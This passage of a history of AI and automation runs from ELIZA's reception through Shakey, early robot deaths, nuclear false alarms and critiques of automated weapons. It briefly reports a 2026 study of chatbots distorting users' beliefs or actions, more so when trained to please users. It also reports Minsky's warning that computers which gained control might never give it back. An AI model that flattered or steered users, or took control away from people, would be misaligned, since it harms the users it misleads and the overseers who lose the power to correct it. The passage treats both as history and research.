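McCarthy's best objection was to the word "obscene". He asked for a definition and wondered how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding it. He also feared that once people regarded research as obscene, some would try to prevent it. Weizenbaum's category included both Colby's therapy program and the wiring of animal brains, which raise different problems. Others also could not use his disgust as a test.

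Not everyone at the AI laboratories dismissed the book. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT agreed with McCarthy's review, but in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976) he set out the book's good points, which he thought "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) of Stanford welcomed "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria", even for readers who already knew what computers could do.

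McCarthy was still arguing with Weizenbaum in 1986. Invention & Technology describes Weizenbaum as a "heretic" at MIT who became famous in Germany but remained a minor figure in American accounts of technology. A fifteenth German printing of his book appeared in 2020 (Sarasin 2022).

### What the archives add

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to be a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret computers, not a chatbot, and that DOCTOR was only an example. The full title of the 1966 paper describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication, and the paper suggests experiments on what makes a machine believable. Researchers have also found an outline in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT, signed by him, for a companion paper about understanding and misunderstanding. In it, he observes that people may feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment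 of what they said.

The outline is good evidence that Weizenbaum was interested in this problem before the book, but it doesn't prove that this was his only purpose. He never ran the experiments, and in the 1966 paper he also hoped for a successor that could store facts and learn from conversation. He later gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a simpler account, that he chose a therapist because the illusion of understanding was easy to create.

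Other people's versions of ELIZA helped obscure whatever Weizenbaum had intended. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, read the paper and wrote his own version in Lisp, which spread through the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a version in BASIC just as home computers were going on sale, and hobbyists typed it in. Most people who encountered ELIZA therefore used a version Weizenbaum had not written. His original code, in a different language, was lost from view for about 50 years until researchers rediscovered it in 2021. A group that included Shrager later got it running on a simulation of the old MIT system.

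### Attachment to chatbots in 2025 and 2026

The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried for ELIZA by 1966 contained about 50 words. Current chatbots can discuss almost anything, and many keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, so people have much better reasons to feel understood than ELIZA's users had.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With around 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defined attachment and how accurately its software detected the signs.

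In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to spend less time with other people. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but let them decide how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

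In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of reliance in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for conversations in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by writing a message to a partner that the user then sends unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed relationships. Users tended to rate conversations with a potential for distortion more favourably, so a company that trains its chatbot to please people could make the problem worse.

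Automated therapy has since had the sort of test that McCarthy wanted. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half were given the chatbot, and the rest were put on a waiting list. After four weeks, the chatbot group had improved more than the waiting-list group, and they rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate one with a human therapist. The result counts against Weizenbaum's doubt that a machine could help people in any reasonable sense. But a comparison with a waiting list cannot show that the program was as good as a therapist, and the trial did not examine whether patients came to see themselves differently.

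China has gone furthest in regulating attachment itself. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly beforehand, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies would disable these agents. A draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have barred companies from designing a service to replace social contact or make users dependent. It would also have required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to intervene if a user showed signs of addiction.

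The draft accepted that companies would offer artificial companions and tried to limit the harm, whereas Weizenbaum had wanted scientists not to build them. It also created a privacy problem, because a company has to analyse what people type to notice that they are becoming dependent. ELIZA's users had raised a similar objection, accusing Weizenbaum of spying when he suggested recording their conversations.

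## Shakey, factory robots and the first robot deaths, 1970 to 1987

ARPA, the Defense Department agency that had helped fund ELIZA, also funded Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on from 1966 to 1972. A computer in another room controlled it, at first by cable and later by radio. Grey Walter's tortoises had only reacted to light and touch, whereas Shakey could plan a series of moves. In November 1970 *Life* magazine called it the "first electronic person". Factories were by then using much simpler robots. In 1979 an automatic storage machine killed a worker in Michigan.

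### How Shakey worked

Nils Nilsson, who helped build Shakey, later collected the team's technical reports in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). The robot carried a television camera, a range-finder that measured distance by reflected light, and wire "cat-whiskers" that detected collisions. It could travel only on nearly flat floors. It had no arm, so it moved boxes by pushing them.

Shakey's builders made its surroundings easy for it to see. They painted the boxes and wedges red, grey or white, lit the rooms evenly to remove most shadows, and fitted a dark moulding along the bottom of the pale walls. They had tried black paint, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. They described the surroundings as "real, but contrived" and called their first step towards general machine vision "very small indeed".

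The computer stored about 170 statements about the rooms, such as which doors joined them and where the boxes stood. A planning program called STRIPS used these statements together with a list, for each action Shakey could perform, of what had to be true beforehand and what would stop being true or become true afterwards. To go through a door, for example, Shakey had to be next to it, and the door had to be clear. The program then deleted the statement that Shakey was in the first room and added one that it was in the second.

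STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. If someone typed an instruction to block a certain door with a certain box, Shakey had to be in the same room as the box to push it. STRIPS therefore looked for an action that would get Shakey into that room, then for whatever that action required, until it reached a condition that was already true. In the reports' example, the finished plan had Shakey go to a door, pass through it, go to a second door, pass through that, and push the box into place.

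The experimenters intended to put another box in front of the second door without telling the computer. The camera would show that the way was blocked, the program would add the new box to its statements, and Shakey would take a different route. The computer would also store the plan in a general form and reuse part of it for the next task. Nilsson's collection describes these as planned experiments with expected results, so its account is better evidence of how the system worked than of how often it succeeded.

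Shakey was slow because it often stood still while the computer analysed a picture or searched for a plan. The Computer History Museum, which now owns it, says the robot led to advances in computer vision and route-finding, though it was not a practical tool.

### The article in *Life*

The *Life* reporter described a much livelier machine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), the robot sets off down a corridor at "about four miles an hour", a brisk walking pace, and looks in at each open door until it finds a block on a platform. It stares for five seconds, fetches a ramp, drives up and pushes the block off. The task was real, and *1967*, a page about Shakey on the website Cyberneticzoo, dates a demonstration of it to 7 October 1969. But the reported speed is hard to reconcile with a robot that had to stop and compute.

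Darrach also reported that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. The real Shakey needed a flat floor, painted boxes and a radio link to a large computer nearby. Darrach made simpler errors too, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

The article is now best known for a forecast it attributed to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT. He supposedly said "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would educate itself to genius level within months, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more likely.

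Minsky later disputed the quotations. In a 1967 book he had predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, which was optimistic but allowed much more time than eight years. Darrach's other mistakes also give some reason to doubt him. Whoever was responsible for the dates, no such machine existed in 1978 or 1985.

According to the article, Minsky also warned that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". He reportedly said that turning off a computer that ran a country's economy or defences would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians, about three years behind, could take advantage. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone put computers in charge of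 systems that society needed to survive. Minsky said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon officials who funded much of the research, and that they didn't seem to understand.

This argument depends on how much people rely on a computer, not on when it arrives, so the failed forecast doesn't refute it. Wiener had feared that operators would not know when to turn a machine off. The new concern was that they might know but rely on the machine too much to do so. Shakey was not evidence of either danger, because nobody depended on it and switching it off would only have stopped it moving boxes.

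### Robots that repeat a recorded task

Darrach thought that, with very little change, Shakey could work in warehouses and on assembly lines. The machines that did such work had nothing like STRIPS. An industrial robot of the 1970s was usually a powerful arm bolted to the floor. A worker moved it through a task with a hand-held control, called a teach pendant, and stored the positions. The arm then repeated the sequence. Unlike a transfer line, it could handle a different part once someone recorded new positions.

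Kawasaki Robotics dates Japan's first domestically made industrial robot to 1969, when Kawasaki built an American design, the Unimate, under licence. It cost 12 million yen and drew interest from industries short of workers. American factories had used robots since 1961. By 1982 they had about 6,200, or 22 per cent of the world total, according to the Centers for Disease Control report *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985).

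If a person stood between two of the recorded positions, the arm usually could not detect them. It kept moving until it hit the person, then kept pushing toward the next position.

### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams, 25, was one of three men who ran a storage system at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. An automatic vehicle fetched parts from the system's tall racks. In January 1979 Williams climbed into the racks and the machine killed him. Most accounts, including *Robot Firm Liable in Death* (Kiska, 1983), a news agency report, date his death to 25 January, but the Michigan Court of Appeals gave the date as the 26th.

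The family's lawyers said that the machine was working too slowly and that somebody had asked Williams to get the parts himself. The machine was still running, silently, and a projecting part of its arm struck his head. According to Kiska, it kept working for about 30 minutes before his colleagues found the body. The court gave a slightly different account in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1987), in which Williams had gone to the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him.

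The family sued Litton, whose Unit Handling Systems division had built the system, arguing that it should have included a device to warn people that the machine was moving. On 9 August 1983, after deliberating for two and a half hours, a jury found Litton negligent and awarded $10 million. Litton then settled for less without admitting fault.

Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, claiming that Ford had agreed to train its employees and keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, but had done neither for Williams. A lockout cuts the power and prevents anyone from restoring it while a person is inside. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because the family had accused Litton itself of negligence and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss.

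So the courts never decided whether Ford had neglected the training or the lockout. Michigan's workers' compensation law also protected employers from ordinary damages claims, which left the machine's manufacturer as the obvious company to sue. The verdict is good evidence that the jury thought the design unsafe, but not of how much Ford was to blame.

The press has told the story mainly as one about a robot. In January 2026, on the anniversary of the death, IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him for 30 Minutes* described it as the first documented case of a robot killing a person. The robot kept working because it had no sensor that could detect him.

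### Kenji Urada and the other Japanese deaths

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died at Kawasaki's factory in Akashi on 4 July 1981. The news came out only in December. The *Deseret News* of Salt Lake City began its headline with "Killer robot" and called him the first victim, although Williams had died more than two years earlier. According to the official account reported in newspapers, a fence surrounded the robot, and opening the fence would have cut the power. Urada apparently climbed over it and then accidentally started the robot. The arm pushed him against another machine.

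The details match the first of four deaths in Japan that researchers from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal research body for workplace safety, summarised without names. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986), a repairman climbed over a fence while a robot was operating, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. The second man had climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. The third restarted a robot before he was completely out of its way. The fourth was unaware that a colleague was about to start a welding robot and was still within its reach.

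Japan amended its safety regulations in 1983 to class some work with industrial robots as "dangerous or harmful", according to *Labor Law*, a survey in a Waseda University law bulletin. Employers had to give special training for that work.

### The die-cast operator in Michigan

On Saturday 21 July 1984, another Michigan worker walked or climbed into the space around a running robot. He was 34, had 15 years' experience of die-casting, and had finished a week's robot training three weeks earlier. The robot took a casting out of one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press, a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. He had an air hose with him, so his colleagues thought he had gone in to clear scrap metal from the floor.

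The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole that the company had installed as a safety device, to stop the arm if it swung too far. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. Colleagues tried several times to move it with a teach pendant and failed. They fetched a second pendant from another robot before the director of manufacturing freed him. He died five days later.

Sanderson and colleagues thought the man's behaviour might have been the major factor, since his trainers and fellow workers had warned him not to enter. Their description of the plant gives at least as much reason to blame the layout. Opening the gate in the safety rail stopped the robot, but the rail also had gaps 32 and 19 inches wide that anyone could walk through. Neither the man nor the managers had noticed that a person could get trapped between the pole and the back of the robot.

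Based on the information available to NIOSH, CDC called this the first documented robot death in the United States, although newspapers had reported the Williams verdict in August 1983. NIOSH may have missed the case, or it may not have counted the storage machine as a robot. The industry defined a robot as a "manipulator" that could be reprogrammed for a variety of tasks, which fits a Unimate arm better than a vehicle that fetches parts from racks.

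### Fences, interlocks, lockout and slow speed

In December 1984 NIOSH issued an alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, and asked managers, designers and inspectors to adopt its recommendations. The industry's trade association was already circulating a draft safety standard. The American National Standards Institute approved the first national version, known as R15.06, in 1986, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace law, published guidelines on robot safety in 1987. Most of the measures in these documents kept people away from moving machinery, and none was meant to make the robot understand what it was doing.

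A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach. The draft standard called for safeguards that matched the type and level of hazard. Sanderson and colleagues regarded ropes, chains and railings only as warnings, because they don't keep anyone out, and suggested a six-foot chain-link fence where the danger was greater. An interlock is a switch on the gate that stops the robot when the gate opens. A fence and interlock together would have blocked the way to the robot in Michigan, where the company put up a chain-link fence after the accident.

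But Urada's fence reportedly had an interlock, and he went over the top. The NIOSH alert therefore recommended a second layer of protection to detect anyone who avoided the gate. This could be a light curtain, which is a row of light beams that stops the robot when a person interrupts one, or a floor sensor that responds to a person's weight. The alert also recommended enough clearance around the robot, including behind it, so that a person it struck would not be caught against a wall or a pole.

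Lockout is meant to keep a stopped robot from starting again. A worker turns off the power, padlocks the switch and keeps the key. The colleague who started the welding robot in Japan couldn't have done so if the man inside had been carrying the key. A lockout would also have stopped the vehicle before Williams climbed into the racks, whether or not it made a noise.

None of this protects the person who teaches the robot, who often has to stand close to the powered arm to see where it is going. The remedy is to limit the arm's speed, and later standards set the limit at 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, an arm half a metre away takes two seconds to reach somebody, long enough to step back or press a stop button. At two metres a second, it takes a quarter of a second, about as long as a person needs to react.

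The early surveys suggest that teaching and repair deserved this attention. CDC cited figures in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2 per cent of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1 per cent in Sweden, while programming and repair accounted for the largest share in both countries. The numbers were small. The Swedish series Sanderson and colleagues describe had 36 accidents, 15 of them during repair, programming or setting up and 14 during normal operation. Still, these figures make it harder to attribute most injuries to workers breaking the rules.

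### Fear of a robot's will

No investigator or court found that a robot had formed an aim of its own in the deaths of 1979 to 1984. Arthur Samuel could have cited every one of them to support his view that machines have no will. The men died partly because the robots had no will and simply carried out their programs, without any information about the people in the way. A machine that could recognise a person and care about the result would have been safer.

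This is weak evidence against the fears in *Life*, though. Minsky's supposed warning was about computers far more intelligent than people, and we can learn little about how they would behave from a robot that cannot detect a man against a pole. The accidents fit Wiener's argument about control better. In Michigan the rescuers had a control in their hands, but they could not work out in time how to move the arm away.

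People treated the machines as characters. The SRI scientists called Shakey "he", and one told Darrach that a person who kept moving the platform during a test felt a "strange prickling" at being hunted by an intelligent machine. The die-cast operator had named his robot Robby. Sanderson and colleagues suggested that workers who think of a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to its dangers. This is plausible, but a nickname is very weak evidence for it, since people also name cars and boats.

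The same researchers visited the plant a month after the death and found little alarm. Workers and union representatives considered robots essential for competing with foreign manufacturers, and workers were eager to learn to operate them.

### Later deaths and the standard of 2025

For a long time, nobody kept a proper count of robot deaths. In Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019), the institute complains that the lack of standard codes for robot injuries made it hard to know how often they happened. Larry Layne, a NIOSH researcher, instead searched the written descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for robot-related words. In a study published in 2023, he found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance.

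That is fewer than two deaths a year, in a country where about 5,000 or more people died at work each year. The true number may be higher, because the search would miss a description that called the robot a machine or a conveyor. Estimating the risk to an individual would also require knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long. A Japanese analysis by Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) likewise found that accidents most often happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

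One of the American deaths closely resembled Williams's. In December 2015 a 45-year-old worker at a bottled-water plant in Washington state reached under the raised forks of a driverless forklift to remove a strip of plastic that was interfering with its sensors. A sticker on the machine warned people to keep clear of the forks. Claims Journal reports that he had not cut the power first.

A fence can't protect workers from a forklift that has to travel through the building. In CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, NIOSH researchers concluded that separating people from robots could no longer be the main protection where the two share a workspace. The title comes from Asimov's first law, which assumed, among other things, that a robot could detect a person. Robots in shared workspaces now need that ability.

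The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, changed accordingly in 2025, when its first revision since 2011 brought requirements for robots that work beside people without a fence into the main text. Such a robot may have to stop when someone enters its area, slow down as they approach, or limit how hard it can press on a human body. The Michigan robot had no such limit in 1984 and kept pushing on the operator's chest until his colleagues got it to move.

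## Computer scientists' objections to automated weapons, from 1979

The computers that monitored for missile attacks on the United States gave several false alarms, each of which officers recognised within minutes. Computer scientists later cited these alarms when they objected to plans to let computers make more of the decisions in a war. At first they mostly objected that the software could not be trusted, but by 2015 many were more worried about weapons that would work well and that almost anyone could buy.

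### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large-scale Soviet attack. A technician had put a training tape that simulated one into a working computer. The computer sent the data to the main warning centres, which Wright (2016) calls inexplicable in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* Bomber crews boarded their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles, but this probably exaggerates how close they came to a decision. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, the last step in the warning procedure was a conference that included the president, and nobody had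 ever called one.

The senators were mainly investigating two alarms from the following June. NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty circuit replaced some zeros with 2s at random, so a field that read 0000 might reach one post as 0002 and another as 2200. The officers at NORAD could not see the errors because they had no display of what their system was sending.

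At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. Within minutes, the officers concluded that the data were wrong. They later told investigators that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. Three days later NORAD found the fault by running the system in the same configuration, but the test caused another false alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

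A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less, so the officers had little time to check. The 1979 alarm was probably the harder one to recognise as false, because a training tape is meant to look like an attack. The numbers would have made sense, so the officers had to rely on the satellites and radars.

Accounts disagree about which alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, with a report of 2,200 missiles. That number contains only digits the faulty circuit could produce, which slightly supports the June date.

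Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. They wrote that the electronic part of the system had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it". They were less sure that the same officers could have handled a real attack preceded by confusing data. NORAD added error checks and a display of its outgoing messages, and the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors before alerting the crews. The congressional auditors at GAO later put the cost of the fixes at over $16 million and the price of the faulty chip at 46 cents. In 1985 they found that false events were still occurring.

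Most false indications never became alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences, about seven a day, to evaluate indications such as heat sources that resembled a missile launch. This practice helped them recognise errors, but it could also make them careless. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to make the same kind of judgement when satellite data indicated several American missiles. UPI (2019) calls his case perhaps the most famous of the near misses.

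### The Strategic Computing plan

A month after Petrov's alarm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded ELIZA and Shakey when it was called ARPA, published a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), argued that battles were getting too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers. Its example was a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. Enemy pilots, who had the same radar, approached in groups of four and then suddenly scattered in four directions. The radar followed the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but programmers at home needed several days to make it.

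DARPA hoped to avoid such failures with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules. For example, a rule might be that a vehicle should turn left if the road ahead is blocked and the map shows a track on that side. DARPA expected that people could revise the rules quickly when circumstances changed, and that the program could explain which rules had led to a decision.

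The plan had one main project for each of the armed services. The Army would get an autonomous reconnaissance vehicle able to cross up to 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA estimated that its navigation program would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 a second, while existing systems applied 50 to 100. Its vision system would need to run at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times as many as the most powerful conventional computers could. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" that monitored the aircraft's systems and took over routine work. The Navy would get a battle-management aid that guessed an enemy's intentions, suggested responses and predicted how each would turn out.

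In the Navy's system, the commander still chose the response. But the plan also mentioned defence against nuclear missiles, where events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". President Reagan had proposed such a defence in March 1983, and his proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, Roland (2002) finds that people supported it for very different reasons. Some saw it as a response to Japanese competition and others as a way to build faster computers. Some critics saw it as a thinly disguised attempt to make "killer robots". One participant at a conference in 1985 said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

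### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. One of them was Severo Ornstein, who had worked on the computers of the American air-defence system early in his career. The list grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which modelled itself on a similar organisation of doctors.

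Computers and People (1985) reprinted CPSR's assessment of the DARPA plan, written by Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. They accepted that AI was an important technology and said they weren't objecting to military projects as such. They argued that the plan gave a "false sense of security" by promising reliable decisions in situations where perhaps neither people nor computers could make them. As evidence, they cited the false warnings, whose causes had included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and the training tape. Each time, people with common sense had been able to step in. They wrote that an expert system had less common sense than a small child, so anything unanticipated was liable to make it behave strangely.

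DARPA's radar story supports this at least as well as it supports the plan. The engineers had tried to make the radar cope with all manoeuvres and decoys, and it failed because they had not thought of one manoeuvre. A program with more rules would have handled four aircraft separating if somebody had written that rule, but the enemy would then have looked for something else.

The objection was weaker against the pilot's associate and the naval aid, because a person remained in charge of both. It applied best to missile defence, which was only a small part of the plan. It also relied partly on what AI could not yet do. The three cited automatic translation as a promise that researchers had failed to keep, but computers now translate well enough for everyday use. Better AI may still fail in situations that nobody has tested, but "less common sense than a small child" is now a poor reason to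 expect failure.

They also quoted a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984. Officials told the senators that space lasers might have to fire at Soviet missiles before the White House could decide, perhaps on a computer's decision. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the programme.

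CPSR's members opposed the government's development of SDI and the Strategic Computing systems, which they expected to contain serious software errors, and wanted limits on military funding for such work. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of the group, note that as a non-profit it could not lobby for particular laws, so it concentrated on educating the public, officials and other programmers. Members disagreed about whether to argue that automated nuclear weapons were wrong or only that they would not work. The technical argument made better use of their expertise, but it gave them no reason to object if the weapons could be made to work.

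### David Parnas's case against the SDI software

David Parnas, a Canadian software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years and had no objection to weapons work, made the best-known technical argument. In 1985 the SDI office appointed him to a panel on computing for battle management, at $1,000 a day. He resigned that June and sent the office eight short essays, which *American Scientist* published in the autumn as "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

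Parnas first explained why people should expect software to be less reliable than other engineered products. If a bridge holds a lorry of 10 tonnes and another of 20, it will almost certainly hold one of 15, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. A program can work for inputs of 10 and 20 but fail for 15, because a wrong instruction may apply only to that case. Testing every case is rarely possible. A program whose behaviour depends on just 40 yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion combinations to test, which would take about 35 years at a thousand a second.

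Every large program therefore starts with errors, and its makers find many of them only when people use it. The SDI software would have to work in much worse conditions. Its designers could not know the requirements in advance, because these depended on missiles and decoys that the Soviet Union could change, partly in response to the defence itself. Nobody could test the whole system in realistic use without a nuclear war. (Wiener's learning machine had to train on war games for the same reason.) The first real use would last perhaps half an hour, too short for programmers to find and correct an error. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident enough in the system to rely on it, though he did not claim that it was certain to fail.

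He also dismissed the usual remedies in his essays. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification says, but the proof doesn't help if the specification leaves out a type of decoy. He expected little from AI either, because he thought expert systems were often sets of rules that happened to work in the cases their developers had tried.

### The Eastport panel's reply

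The rest of the panel, the Eastport Study Group, chaired by Danny Cohen, reported in December 1985. It agreed with Parnas more than the public argument suggested, since it also thought that software was the central problem. It criticised the contractors for designing the satellites and weapons before the software, and for relying on tight central control of the whole battle. But it concluded that a defence was feasible if its designers chose a simpler structure, in which battle stations worked largely independently and exchanged little information.

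Such a design would waste some shots. If 100 missiles are in flight and the stations fire 100 accurate shots at random targets without coordinating, about 37 missiles escape because some of the others are targeted more than once. With 300 shots, about five escape. The panel was willing to pay for extra weapons to get programs that were smaller and easier to test, and it expected that engineers could infer the performance of the whole system from tests of its parts.

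That inference requires the stations to fail independently. If five stations each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and any one of them could stop the missile, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. But if all five run the same program, and the failures come from a flaw in it, such as mistaking a new decoy for a warhead, they all fail together and the chance is still one in ten. Supporters of SDI often cited the telephone network as a large, reliable, decentralised system. In January 1990 one faulty instruction, copied into all 114 of AT&T's long-distance switches, disrupted the network for nine hours.

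In October 1985, Joseph Weizenbaum and Parnas debated Cohen and Charles Seitz, another member of the panel, at MIT. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the national press covered the debate. The two sides partly had different purposes in mind for the missile shield. Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". But the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 long-range warheads, so a shield that stopped 90 per cent would still let through 1,000, too many for anyone to give up deterrence. Such a shield might still be worth having to make an attacker doubt that a first strike would succeed. The panel's design was reasonable for this second purpose, but it didn't answer Parnas's objection to the first.

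Later experience supports Parnas's point about use. In February 1991 an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 soldiers. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary numbers cannot represent exactly, so each count was wrong by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours without a restart, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels over half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked in the wrong place. The designers had not expected the battery to run for that long. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Israel's Iron Dome has intercepted thousands of rockets since 2011, which shows that automatic defences can work. But its engineers could improve it after each real attack, an opportunity they would not have with a shield against nuclear war.

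### What became of the projects

*The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes the vehicle that DARPA's contractor showed in May 1985. It followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. Later versions went faster, but none came close to crossing 50 kilometres of open country, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle as a military demonstration before the end of the decade. The agency spent over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. Much of the money went into faster computers and basic AI research, so people who had wanted those could call the programme a success.

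The government spent about $30 billion on SDI and never built the shield. In 1993 the Clinton administration closed the SDI office and turned to defences against smaller attacks. The collapse of the Soviet Union, the enormous costs and the fact that the lasers were decades from being ready explain this better than the critics' objections do. Roland describes the early Strategic Computing programme as suffering from a struggle between its own managers. Parnas and CPSR did have a smaller effect. They made software a public issue, and even the Eastport panel treated it as one. Their argument did not settle the matter, since President Trump ordered a new national missile shield in January 2025, again with interceptors in space.

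CPSR named an award after Norbert Wiener, who had refused to help a missile builder, and gave the first one to Parnas. As the Cold War ended, the group turned to privacy and civil liberties. Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* includes the notice of CPSR's closure.

### The open letter of 2015

The next large protest was about much smaller weapons. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. They had to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not ban such weapons but required senior officials to review them, with exceptions such as systems that defend ships against missiles. It left the meaning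 of "appropriate" to depend on the circumstances. The Pentagon kept the "appropriate levels" wording when it revised the directive in January 2023.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than a thousand people signed it at first, and several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually did. The signatories expected that armed drones that could find and kill people matching a description would be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no rare materials, so the signatories predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

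Parnas's argument is of little use against small drones, because armies can test them thousands of times and correct their software between battles, and many users would accept a weapon that fails one time in five. The letter conceded that such weapons might save the lives of the soldiers they replaced, but said this would make it easier to start wars. Opponents of a ban, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, replied that a machine does not panic or take revenge and might eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. That is possible, but only if the machine's owners want to spare civilians.

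A ban would also be hard to check. The only difference between a drone that attacks on its own and one that waits for permission may be its software, which an army could change overnight. The war in Ukraine has made it harder to say which drones count as autonomous, because both sides have used drones that keep flying towards a target picked by an operator even after jamming cuts the radio link. The letter was right that simple autonomous weapons would come soon and be cheap, but evidence of drones choosing people to kill without an operator is still scarce and disputed.

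### The UN talks

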